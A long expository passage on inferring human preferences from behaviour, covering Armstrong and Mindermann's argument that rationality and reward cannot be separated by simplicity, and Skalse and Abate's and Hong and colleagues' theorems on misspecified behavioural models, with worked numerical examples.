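They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. For a planner-reward pair, the program must output both halves. They then list six operations that any ordinary programming language can express in a few lines:

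- attach a reward function of zero to a planner
- attach the greedy planner p_g to a reward function
- apply a planner to a reward function to get a policy
- put a minus sign in front of both halves of a pair
- turn a policy into the planner that always returns it
- turn a policy into the reward function R_π.

Chaining these operations converts any compatible pair into any of the three degenerate pairs. Suppose the shortest program for any pair compatible with Bob's behaviour is a million bits long. A longer program can run it to get a planner and a reward function, then apply the planner to the reward function to get Bob's policy. It can then build the planner that always returns this policy and pair it with a reward of zero. This pair is the indifferent account of Bob, and its program is a few lines longer than the original. The other two degenerate pairs take a few more lines.

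Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if each of these conversions, and the double minus sign, adds at most c bits to the length of a pair. In such a language, all three degenerate pairs are therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. If c is 500, none of them is longer than 1,000,500 bits.

By the same reasoning, the original and its mirror image differ in length by at most c bits, because applying the double minus sign twice restores the original pair. In practice the gap may be close to zero, since a program can search for the smallest number as easily as the largest, and can store a list of negated rewards as easily as a list of rewards. Program length can't be used to tell which list contains what Bob wants.

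Limiting the running time as well as the length changes little. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair seems slower, because it has to run the policy once for each available action to find the one that R_π rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a planner that avoids this by reading the reward function's source code, finding the policy inside it, and running that policy once.

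Penalising complexity in only one half of the pair also fails, since each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures of them. An observer could use the indifferent account for Bob's working hours and the rational one for his evenings, then move the boundary between those periods until the two halves of the pair were about equally complex.

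### What remains a conjecture

The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair, but not that they are shorter than the sensible one. The difference matters because a standard simplicity prior halves an object's probability with every extra bit. Suppose the shortest pair takes a million bits and the indifferent pair takes at most 500 more. If the sensible pair were the shortest and the indifferent pair needed all 500 extra bits, the prior would favour the sensible pair by 2⁵⁰⁰ to one. If the sensible pair instead needed 1,010,000 bits, the prior would favour the indifferent pair by at least 2⁹⁵⁰⁰ to one.

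Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is well above the minimum. They say that a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and that finding one would probably solve the whole problem. Their first reason for the conjecture is that human biases are so detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this effect is in every situation, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

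They also point out that people disagree about what is rational. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of a puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about the rational choice and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular split of Bob's policy would therefore contain information about the person who made it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

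The first of these reasons shows less than it seems to. The sensible pair is complicated, but so is Bob's policy, which every compatible pair has to reproduce. If Bob's brain holds something like wants and then plans to satisfy them, the shortest program for his behaviour might contain the sensible pair. The degenerate pairs, which start from the finished policy, would then be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's results are consistent with this possibility.

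A better version of the argument compares the regret each pair implies. Under the rational and indifferent accounts, Bob never loses any reward by acting as he does, and under the anti-rational account he loses 1 at every step. The sensible pair gives a different loss in almost every state. Its program must produce both the policy and these losses, so it can be as short as the others only if a short calculation can derive the losses from the policy. Nobody has found such a calculation, which is some evidence that none exists, though nobody has found the shortest program for Bob's behaviour either.

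One of the NIPS reviewers raised this gap. The submitted version assumed that human bias stays complex even after one knows the policy, which the reviewer called a strong assumption without justification. The reviewer also noted that if the constant is large, many pairs count as among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's reply persuaded the reviewer to accept the assumption, but the assumption remains unproved. Armstrong later said in a short talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which is a claim that assumes the conjecture is true.

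Christiano gives what may be the best reason to believe the conjecture. He argues that human decisions come from a tangle of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, rather than from a rational agent with noise added. If so, the shortest program for Bob's behaviour probably doesn't cleanly separate his wants from his mistakes. But the same argument also makes it doubtful that there is one sensible pair of rationality model and reward to find.

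The mirror-image result does not depend on any conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, its opposite would be at most c bits longer.

### The choice of language

Program length depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account of Bob is the single symbol 0. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same object differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. In ordinary prediction this hardly matters in the long run, because new data eventually outweigh any fixed advantage the language gives to one account. Here all the compatible pairs make the same predictions, so no data can outweigh that advantage.

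The argument therefore depends on the language being reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what "reasonable" should mean. Their own definition requires only that six simple operations be short. A language that made the sensible pair much shorter than its rivals would already have to contain a detailed theory of what humans want.

People may have such a language in their heads. Working out what a friend wants feels easy, and Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people do easily are very hard to program.

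Rohin Shah, who republished an early version of the argument, thought that the proof did not clearly carry over to practical machine-learning methods. Instead of minimising Kolmogorov complexity, these methods use regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions in cruder ways. Shah still thought the proof suggested that they would fail too.

### What people say and what happens inside them

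Asking Bob what he wants does not settle the question, because talking is also behaviour. A complete policy already includes everything he would say, so the degenerate accounts cover it. If Bob says he wishes he could quit, then on the rational account he says so to please his doctor. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) extends this argument to psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. One of the simplest explanations for all of them is that their writers are perfectly rational and write whatever serves their purposes, as a dishonest politician might.

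In a comment on that post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Bob smokes but may approve of a plan that keeps cigarettes out of the house. If acting and approving draw on the same wants but are subject to different biases, the differences between them would show where some of the biases are. Martin expected this to reduce the assumptions an observer needs, but not eliminate them. The observer still has to assume that the wants stay the same between acting and approving while the biases change.

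Looking inside the agent helps more, though again only with an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand and a confident opponent. The player calls, matching the opponent's bet instead of giving up the hand. The player may want the money and think the hand will win. Alternatively, the player may be in love with the opponent, want to lose, and judge from the opponent's confidence that calling will achieve that. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. The player's algorithm would distinguish them. One version estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from the opponent's manner and calls if it is below half. But this works only if the parts of the algorithm with names like "chance of winning" really represent what their names suggest, and the parts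 of a brain have no such labels.

Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple machine that presses one button repeatedly. If someone outside presses a switch, the machine changes to another button, and a second press of the switch changes it back. This is the machine's entire algorithm, and knowing it does not favour any of three interpretations. The machine may like the first button, in which case the switch forces it to press one it doesn't like. It may like the second, in which case the switch frees it to press the one it likes. Or the switch may change which button it likes.

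A second post titled *Learning human preferences*, on what an observer can learn from different levels of access, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: how an agent behaves, what mechanism produces that behaviour, and which parts of the mechanism are beliefs, preferences or decision rules. Simplicity is a good guide for inferring the mechanism from behaviour, much as it is in physics, but a poor one for labelling the mechanism's parts. The simplest labelling calls almost everything a decision rule and leaves the preferences nearly empty, as in the indifferent account of Bob.

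*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the question from an agent's reward function to its whole model of the world, including its beliefs about what causes what. Several such models can fit the same behaviour but lead to different actions when circumstances change. The paper works out which actions remain possible for an AI system given that uncertainty. This is a more modest aim than finding the true goal, and it yields guarantees for some kinds of change.

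### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer must add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or rationality that no observation of behaviour could establish. The post *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that distinguish between pairs of rationality model and reward that produce the same policy. One example is the assumption that people regret what they say they regret. If Bob says every Sunday that he wishes he had not smoked that week, this assumption rules out the account in which he wanted to smoke. People sometimes lie about regret, so a companion post discusses using its signs in the brain and body instead, though someone would then have to decide which signs indicate genuine regret.

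People clearly make such assumptions, since they constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share prior beliefs that they did not get from observation alone. The practical question is how many of these beliefs an observer would have to write down.

In a comment on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a reader argued that everyday examples were enough to dismiss the anti-rational and indifferent accounts. That morning the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, although stabbing oneself was also possible. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that a vast number of wrong ones would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Ruling them all out by example would amount to writing the right one by hand. Armstrong later asked for explicit constraints, and the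 reader proposed scoring each pair of a rationality model and a reward function on how well the pair predicts behaviour, whether the reward function favours what people do over what they don't do, how simple the rationality model is, and how simple the reward function is.

Bob's case supports Armstrong's side of this exchange. Everything Bob does about cigarettes is effective. He buys them in time, carries a lighter and arranges his breaks around them. The account in which he simply values smoking is short, predicts his behaviour well and favours what he does, so it would score at least as well as the account in which he is addicted. Another reader, who had suggested requiring the planner to be good at earning its reward, noticed a similar problem and added that this rule tends to pick out simple intermediate goals.

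Stronger assumptions about the planner can still make it possible to infer a good deal about the reward, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows for an agent that is learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero as it learns, the observer can rule out the mirror image and identify the action the agent prefers in each state. The observer generally learns nothing about how the agent ranks the other actions, because an agent that ends up always choosing the best one need not show any preference among the rest. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, the agent's errors reveal the ranking, and the paper proves bounds on the error in the inferred reward function that depend on how often the agent visits each state. The paper also notes that this assumption is unrealistic for people, since a perfectly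 Boltzmann-rational agent has to know its Q-values exactly.

Boltzmann rationality is therefore a normative assumption too. It is strong enough that the theorem no longer applies, but in Bob's case it gives the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for something between Boltzmann rationality and no assumption. They mention, as a promising first attempt, algorithms that start from noisy rationality and then learn the planner.

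In the 2020 post, Armstrong describes two possible results of giving an algorithm a few labelled examples of biases and preferences. In the optimistic case, the labels give the algorithm a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can then read psychology and fiction as evidence about preferences and not merely as more behaviour. In the pessimistic case, the categories are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very similar to a taste and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias, so an algorithm that learned "bias" from some of these might misclassify the others. A more intelligent algorithm would not fix this, because the fault would be in the categories. Armstrong left open which case is real, and the post on levels of access treats it as a question for experiment.

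## Proofs about which wrong noise models still recover the right preferences

Assuming Boltzmann rationality gives the wrong answer about Bob. The assumption is wrong about almost everyone to some degree, but an observer who makes it may still infer many people's goals correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann had left the planner completely open. In 2023, Skalse and Abate instead took each of the three standard behavioural models and worked out how far an agent's planner can depart from it before an observer who assumes that model infers the wrong preferences.

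### When a wrong model counts as harmless

Call the observer's behavioural model f and the agent's planner g. Both take a reward function and return a policy. The agent has a true reward function R\*, so its policy is g(R\*). With unlimited data the observer knows this policy exactly, and settles on a reward function R′ that would produce it under the assumed model:

f(R′) = g(R\*)

If f and g differ, R′ may not be what the agent wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also notes that a wrong model still implies a well-defined reward function, though not necessarily the agent's own.

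Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if R′ is equivalent to R\* for every possible R\*. They also require that f can produce every policy that g can, so that the data are always possible under f. Suppose f allows only one action in each state, but the driver from the town of one-way streets takes the High Street on some mornings and the river road on others. Then no reward function solves the equation, and the result depends on how the algorithm handles impossible data. If f is Boltzmann rationality, every action has some probability, so the condition excludes agents who never take some action. Skalse and Abate expect this to matter little, because most sensible algorithms would treat such an action as very rare.

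The definition also requires f to give the right answer when f is the true model. Otherwise f could pass only because g never produces the behavior for which f gives wrong answers.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether R′ and R\* are equivalent. The weaker one requires them to have the same optimal policies, which is enough for a helper who can find and follow an optimal policy. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, including policies that choose actions partly at random. A helper who cannot find or follow an optimal policy needs this full ranking to know which of two imperfect policies is better.

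Under either standard, a wrong model cannot recover more than the right one would. A driver who always follows the car in front behaves the same way whatever their goal, so no model of their behaviour can recover that goal.

### Changes to the reward function that keep the ranking

Some changes to a reward function leave its ranking of policies the same, so an observer whose inferred reward differs from the true one only in these ways still ranks every policy correctly. In the example used here, a traveller moves between two states, a harbour and an island, with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

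Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, which leaves the ranking of plans from any starting state unchanged. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 0 at the harbour and 10 on the island. Shaping then adds 9 for crossing to the island, subtracts 10 for going back, subtracts 1 for each step spent on the island, and adds nothing for waiting at the harbour. The new reward function seems to describe someone who loves the crossing and dislikes the island, but the changes cancel out over any plan that starts at the harbour. A traveller who crosses and comes straight back gains 9 and then loses 10 × 0.9 = 9. One who crosses and stays gains 9 and then loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, which also adds up to 9. Every plan that starts on the island is worth 10 less than before, so the order of those plans stays the same too.

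S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the expected reward. Suppose bad weather turns the ferry back on 20% of trips. A traveller who gets 5 for reaching the island and 0 for being turned back has an expected reward of 4 from boarding. A second traveller, who gets 0 for reaching the island and 20 for being turned back, also has an expected reward of 4. If their other rewards are the same, they will board equally often, even though the first prefers to reach the island and the second prefers to be turned back.

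Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant turns one into the other. They write a policy's value as a weighted sum of expected rewards, where each weight measures how often, after discounting, the policy takes a given action in a given state. If two such sums rank all policies the same way, they can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Counting dimensions then shows that shaping and redistribution are the only ways to add a constant. For example, with two states and two actions in each, there are four expected rewards, but policies can vary the weights in only two independent ways. The rewards can therefore change in two other independent ways without affecting the ranking, one for each state's potential Φ.

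### What Boltzmann rationality tolerates

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the optimal policies if and only if the agent gives every action a nonzero probability and, for every reward function it might have, gives its best actions the highest probability in every state.

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values 2, 1 and 0, and the situation ends after the choice. The observer assumes β = 1, so the inferred difference between two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Setting the third action's value to 0 gives these results:

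| Agent's choice probabilities | Inferred Q-values | Best action recovered | Full ranking recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% (Boltzmann, β = 1) | 2, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% (Boltzmann, β = 0.5) | 1, 0.5, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.92, 0.41, 0 | Yes | No |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.51, −0.41, 0 | Yes | No |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 0.41, 0.92, 0 | No | No |

The softmax always gives better actions higher probability, so the observer takes the agent's most frequent action in a state to be its best. A helper who then optimises R′ in the same environment will do whatever the agent does most often in each state. The helper therefore avoids the agent's occasional slips but repeats any mistake that is more common than the right choice.

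Many agents that are far from Boltzmann-rational pass this test. One takes its best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, however bad the alternatives are. Another is a driver who is careful at some junctions and careless at others. A systematic bias can also be harmless if it raises the river road's share from 20% to 40% but the High Street, the better route, keeps 45%, because the observer still identifies the best route.

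The short-sighted agent fails because it takes the small immediate reward 94% of the time, although on reflection it values the later one more. A driver who cares only about the bakery but takes the river road on 70% of mornings also fails. By this standard, a systematic bias does harm if it makes an inferior action the most likely choice in even one state.

The theorem requires the agent to take equally good actions equally often, which is slightly stricter than a helper needs. If a driver turns right 60% of the time at a junction where both streets are equally good, the driver seems to prefer the right-hand street. The inferred reward function then has fewer optimal policies than the true one, but a helper who followed one of those policies would lose no reward.

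The observer can't tell from the model's fit whether the inferred preferences are wrong. In every row of the table, the inferred values reproduce the agent's probabilities exactly. This is possible because any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is the softmax of some set of Q-values, and any set of Q-values corresponds to some reward function. To find out whether the agent's most probable actions are its best ones, the observer needs information beyond the recorded behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards the observer already knows or can label. The observer can use these tasks to fit a behavioural model or to learn to predict rewards directly from behaviour.

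### Why only β can be wrong if the ranking matters

Recovering the full ranking of policies requires much more. In the third row of the table, the agent's probabilities are in the right order, but the inferred differences between successive Q-values are 0.51 and 0.41, while the true differences are equal. Always taking the second action has a true value of 1, and a mixed policy that takes the first action 45% of the time and the third 55% has a true value of 0.9. From the inferred Q-values, the observer calculates 0.405 and 0.412, and so wrongly ranks the mixed policy higher.

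Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the full ranking only if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, though the observer may have the wrong value of β. The proof uses a lemma that applies to any behavioural model. Suppose an observer who assumes a model f gets the right answer when the agent follows f. The observer also gets the right answer when the agent follows a different planner exactly when that planner acts on the agent's reward function as f would act on an equivalent one.

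For the full ranking, the possible replacements are those from the harbour example. Potential shaping changes all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, and S′-redistribution doesn't change them at all, so neither affects a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices. That leaves multiplication by a positive constant, which has the same effect on behaviour as a change in β. The only wrong planners that still give the right ranking are therefore Boltzmann-rational ones with a different positive β. In the table, the observer who assumes β = 1 when the agent has β = 0.5 infers every value at half its size but still gets the order right.

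β may even depend on the reward function, so the agent can be more careful in pursuing some goals than others. It may not depend on the state. Suppose a driver has β = 2 in the morning and β = 0.5 in the evening, and at each time the better of two streets is worth 1 more. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers differences of 2 and 0.5. The observer would recommend the right street both times, but would think the morning choice mattered four times as much. A helper with time to correct only one of the two choices might then give up a large improvement in the evening for a smaller one in the morning.

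In 2024, Skalse and Abate gave a reason to expect a similar result for noise models other than the softmax. Suppose a behavioural model is continuous, so that a small enough change in the reward function makes only a small change in the policy, and suppose it ignores the overall size of the rewards. Shrinking all the rewards towards zero then never changes the policy, so the policy must be the same as that of an agent with no preferences. This holds for every reward function, so the model predicts the same behaviour whatever the agent wants. A useful continuous model must therefore respond to the size of the rewards in some cases. If it does so throughout, as the softmax does, an observer can get the size wrong without affecting the ranking.

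### The other two standard models

The optimality model tolerates no error, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate treat it as a record of which actions the agent takes in each state, but not how often, since an optimal agent may divide its choices between equally good actions in any way. If the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes, two reward functions produce the same record exactly when they have the same optimal policies. Any other planner must therefore produce, for at least one reward function, a record that points to the wrong optimal policies. For example, a Boltzmann-rational driver eventually takes all three streets, so the optimality model implies that the driver finds them equally good.

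Boltzmann rationality leaves more room for error because the observer infers the strength of preferences from how often each action is chosen, and errors in that strength don't matter if the observer needs only the optimal policies.

Even an observer who correctly assumes the agent is optimal cannot recover the full ranking, because there are infinitely many rankings but only finitely many patterns of best actions. The 2024 paper adds one exception, an environment with a single state and two actions. The agent can then prefer either action or neither, which gives three patterns and three rankings.

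Under the stricter standard, the result for maximum causal entropy is similar to the one for Boltzmann rationality. An observer who assumes maximum causal entropy recovers the full ranking only if the sole error is in the entropy weight α. The weaker standard allows more errors, but Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of the planners that qualify and did not state the result as a theorem.

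An observer who assumes the wrong one of these two popular models can infer the wrong preferences. In Ziebart and colleagues' example, two of three routes share a first road. If the separate route is worth 0.2 more than each of the others, with α = 1 and no discounting, a maximum-entropy traveller still takes the shared road 62% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 then concludes that the shared road is better by 0.49. If instead all three routes are equally good and the traveller is Boltzmann-rational, an observer who assumes maximum entropy concludes that the separate route is better by 0.69.

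### What prior knowledge adds

The theorems allow the agent to have any reward function, but real observers usually know something about what the agent wants. They might assume, for instance, that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features such as time and cost. Skalse and Abate show that restricting the reward functions in this way changes the results little.

A wrong model fails if the observer would confuse two reward functions that are not equivalent, because the observer's model f produces from one the same policy that the agent's true model g produces from the other. Removing reward functions cannot create such a pair, so every guarantee survives as long as f can still produce every policy the agent might show. A restriction can turn a failure into a success only if it removes every confused pair. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality and wants the full ranking, then for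 every remaining reward function, the agent's policy must match a Boltzmann-rational policy with some β.

Severely restricting the possible reward functions can make a wrong model harmless. For example, if the agent wants only one thing and gets it by a single move between two states, a wrong discount factor does no harm because it has no effect on which policies are optimal, though few people have goals that simple. An observer can also accept a probabilistic guarantee. If the true reward function has a 95% chance of being sparse, meaning that it rewards few things, and the algorithm always chooses a sparse one when it can, robustness among sparse reward functions is enough to give the right answer at least 95% of the time.

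Preferring certain reward functions, such as simple ones, does not help on its own when the noise model is wrong. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that, under either standard, it makes no difference which of the reward functions that fit the data an algorithm chooses. If the model would give the right answer when correct, all the reward functions that fit a given policy are equivalent, so if one is wrong they all are.

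### Limits of the theorems

The proofs assume that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. When the observer has seen only a few choices, a wrong β can still distort the inferred preferences, because β determines how much weight each choice gets relative to the observer's prior beliefs.

They also assume that the helper will use the inferred reward function in the environment where the observer learned it. If a new ferry crosses in any weather, the traveller who wanted to reach the island will keep boarding and the one who hoped for a storm will stop, though their earlier behaviour could not distinguish them. The observer must also have the right discount factor and the right model of how actions lead to states, because an error in either can make the inference fail both standards.

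Skalse and Abate analyze only three models in detail, all of which discount the future exponentially and treat gains and losses alike. They left more realistic models to later work, some of which appears in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024).

Finally, the 2023 results treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so a tiny error counts the same as a complete reversal. In the table, the agent that chooses the three actions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time differs from the Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 0.5 by less than two percentage points on each action. The observer recovers the full ranking only for the Boltzmann-rational agent, although the Q-values it infers for the two agents are within 0.1 of each other. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper therefore also measures how far the inferred reward function is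 from the true one.

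## Proofs about the size of the error when the model is nearly right

No behavioural model fits people perfectly, so an observer needs to know how much harm a small error in the model does. Every improvement in the model is worth having if a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward function, but better models offer much less protection if a tiny error can reverse the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, and came to an optimistic conclusion. Skalse and Abate (2024) came to a pessimistic one in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

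### A quirk in exactly the wrong place

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by a list of numbers θ, which might include the value of a goal. The observer chooses the θ that makes the record most probable under the assumed model. The error in the reward is the squared distance between this estimate and the true θ. The error in the model is the KL divergence between what the agent does and what the model predicts for the same reward function.

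Their discouraging theorem concerns agents who choose from a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any record and any assumed model, there is an agent whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward function, but for whom the squared error is more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is also the one the agent's policy makes most likely. (The "half" is slightly too strong. If the estimate is in the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, the true value is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the largest possible. The construction does guarantee roughly a quarter.)

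In their example, an agent sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and a higher θ means that it prefers higher settings. This agent's θ is close to 0, but the agent overrates a tiny interval at the top of the dial, where its probability density is a billion times what the model predicts. An observer who sees only one choice, in that interval, infers a θ close to 1. If the interval covers a trillionth of the dial, the agent lands in it about 6 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01.

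The general proof uses the same construction, with a tiny interval around every recorded action. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the agent's quirk has to occur at the recorded actions. The record is also unrepresentative, even though it consists of the agent's most likely single settings. An observer of the dial would need to watch about 1,700 choices, on average, to see one in the interval, and by then the ordinary choices would have shown that the agent prefers low settings.

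### A bound that depends on curvature

The encouraging theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. The probability therefore cannot fall and then rise again as θ increases. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla: improving the chocolate will never make them switch to vanilla. But they also found a simple exception in a grid of nine cells, where going up from the centre is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises as θ increases.

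Under this assumption, the expected error has a limit:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × expected KL divergence

The KL divergence here compares the two policies at the true reward function only, and averages over the states the agent actually visits.

With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound. The observer's estimate is the θ that best fits the behaviour. If the true θ has a KL divergence of K, the estimate fits better by at most K, because KL divergence can't be below zero. If the curve bends by at least c, moving a distance d from the estimate worsens the fit by at least cd²/2. So if the true θ is a distance d from the estimate, cd²/2 is at most K, and d² is at most 2K/c. This argument needs log-concavity only for the observer's model, while Hong and colleagues assume it for the agent's policy too.

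Suppose a person with β = 1 chooses between a reward of 0.7 now and a reward of θ after four steps, where the true value of θ is 1. The person discounts with γ = 0.9, but the observer assumes γ = 0.95. The person takes the immediate reward 51% of the time, while the observer's model with the true θ predicts 47%, so the KL divergence is 0.0031. If θ can be anything from 0 to 1, c is 0.147 and the bound on the squared error is 0.043. The observer infers a θ of 0.81, which gives a squared error of 0.038, close to the bound.

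The bound is much weaker when c is small, which happens when the agent's choices are nearly certain. If θ is the log-odds of one option over another and can be as high as 5, c is at most 0.0066, and the bound is 300 times the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues also slightly overstate their result when they say that refining the model will "monotonically improve" the inferred reward. A better model lowers the limit on the error, but the error itself could still rise after some refinements.

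### What the bound gives for two common biases

To use the theorem, an observer needs some idea of how large the KL divergence is. Hong and colleagues bound it for two biases, assuming that the agent's policy and the model's policy are both softmaxes over soft Q-values with β = 1.

The first bias is a false belief about how the world works. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example, and to overestimate their control over chance events. If |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward, and Δ the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities of what an action leads to, then:

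KL divergence ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

The other bias is short-sightedness, where the agent plans with γ₁ and the observer assumes γ₂:

KL divergence ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

Both bounds shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be very large. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the second bound is 8 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 80. A model that gave each action a probability of 25% whatever the agent wanted would never have a KL divergence above log 4, or 1.39. The second bound falls to that level only if the agent's discount factor is within about 0.0004 of an assumed 0.95.

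The bound for false beliefs is no tighter. Suppose a ferry turns back on 20% of trips and a traveller thinks it turns back on 10%. Then Δ is 0.2, and with γ = 0.9 and four actions the bound is 160.

These figures show how loose the bounds are and don't measure the actual errors. For the choice between 0.7 now and 1 later, which has two actions, the formula gives 40, but the actual KL divergence is 0.0031. Hong and colleagues also found small reward errors in their 2022 experiments when the model was close to the agent's behaviour. But an observer who has only these formulas cannot rule out a large error.

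### A distance that compares rankings

Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error as the distance between two reward functions treated as lists of numbers. Doubling every reward can produce a list far from the original without changing what the agent prefers. A reward function with very small values is close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

They use the STARC distance instead, short for standardised reward comparison. It takes three steps:

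1. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution don't affect the ranking of policies, so take all the versions of a reward function that differ only in these ways and keep the one with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of its squared values).
2. Divide that version by its length, which removes differences of scale.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the length of the difference between the two results.

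The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that makes the agent indifferent between all policies is at a distance of 0.5 from any that does not. Under Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between two reward functions, and a right angle gives 0.71, although they describe 0.5 as nearly a right angle.

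In a single choice, the first step just subtracts the average. The agent from the previous section whose three actions had Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 therefore has the standardised values 0.71, 0 and −0.71. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would make these errors:

| Agent's choice probabilities | Inferred Q-values | STARC distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0 |
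| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.92, 0.41, 0 | 0.03 |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.51, −0.41, 0 | 0.47 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 0.41, 0.92, 0 | 0.53 |

The last three rows fail equally by the stricter standard of the 2023 theorems, but by the new distance the error in the second row is slight. In the third row, the observer identifies the best action correctly but still scores almost as badly as in the fourth, because the distance also covers cases where a helper has to choose between the other two actions.

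The STARC distance also bounds worst-case regret. Suppose a helper switches from one policy to another that the inferred reward function ranks at least as high. The largest share of the attainable reward that the helper can lose by switching is at most a constant times the distance, and at least a smaller constant times it. Worst-case regret in that environment is therefore low if and only if the distance is small.

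### Similar behaviour from opposite preferences

Skalse and Abate then prove that a small change in behaviour is harmless exactly when the model separates reward functions, meaning that any two distant reward functions lead to clearly different policies. If two distant reward functions lead to almost the same policy, an agent could behave as the model predicts except that it swaps those two policies. Its behaviour would be very close to the model's predictions, but the observer would get its preferences badly wrong.

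No continuous model separates reward functions in this way, and both softmax models are continuous. Suppose a driver with β = 1 values the High Street 0.01 more than the river road. This driver takes the High Street 50.25% of the time, and a driver with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. The STARC distance between their reward functions is 1, the largest possible, but their behaviour differs by only half a percentage point.

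Skalse and Abate show that setting a minimum size for the reward function does not rule out people who are almost indifferent, because potential shaping can make the numbers in a reward function as large as one likes without strengthening any preference.

A minimum size *after* the first step of standardisation does help, at least for Boltzmann rationality. If the driver's two routes must differ by at least 1, the High Street's share is at least 73% or at most 27%, so it must change by at least 46 percentage points to reverse the inferred preference. There must also be a maximum size, because when preferences are very strong, behaviour reveals little beyond the best action. With Q-values of 20, 10 and 0, or of 20, 0 and 10, an agent with β = 1 takes the first action more than 99.99% of the time, although the two reward functions are 0.5 apart. Between two such limits, any two reward functions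 that are at least a given STARC distance apart lead to policies that differ by some minimum amount. That amount may be small, but it means that a small enough change in behaviour does only limited harm.

### A small error in the discount factor

Theorems in the 2024 paper show that an observer who uses one of the three standard models cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 if the discount factor or the observer's map of how actions lead to states is even slightly wrong. An error anywhere in the map is enough, but the result for the discount factor also requires that the agent's actions affect which states it reaches.

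Skalse and Abate explain the result with a trip that is either direct or passes through a halfway stop. Suppose the direct trip has a reward of 0, reaching the stop has a reward of −36, and going on from there has a reward of 40. A Boltzmann-rational person who plans with γ = 0.9 values the detour at −36 + 0.9 × 40 = 0, so they take each route half the time. If the signs are reversed, so that the rewards on the detour are 36 and then −40, its value is still 0 and the person still takes each route half the time.

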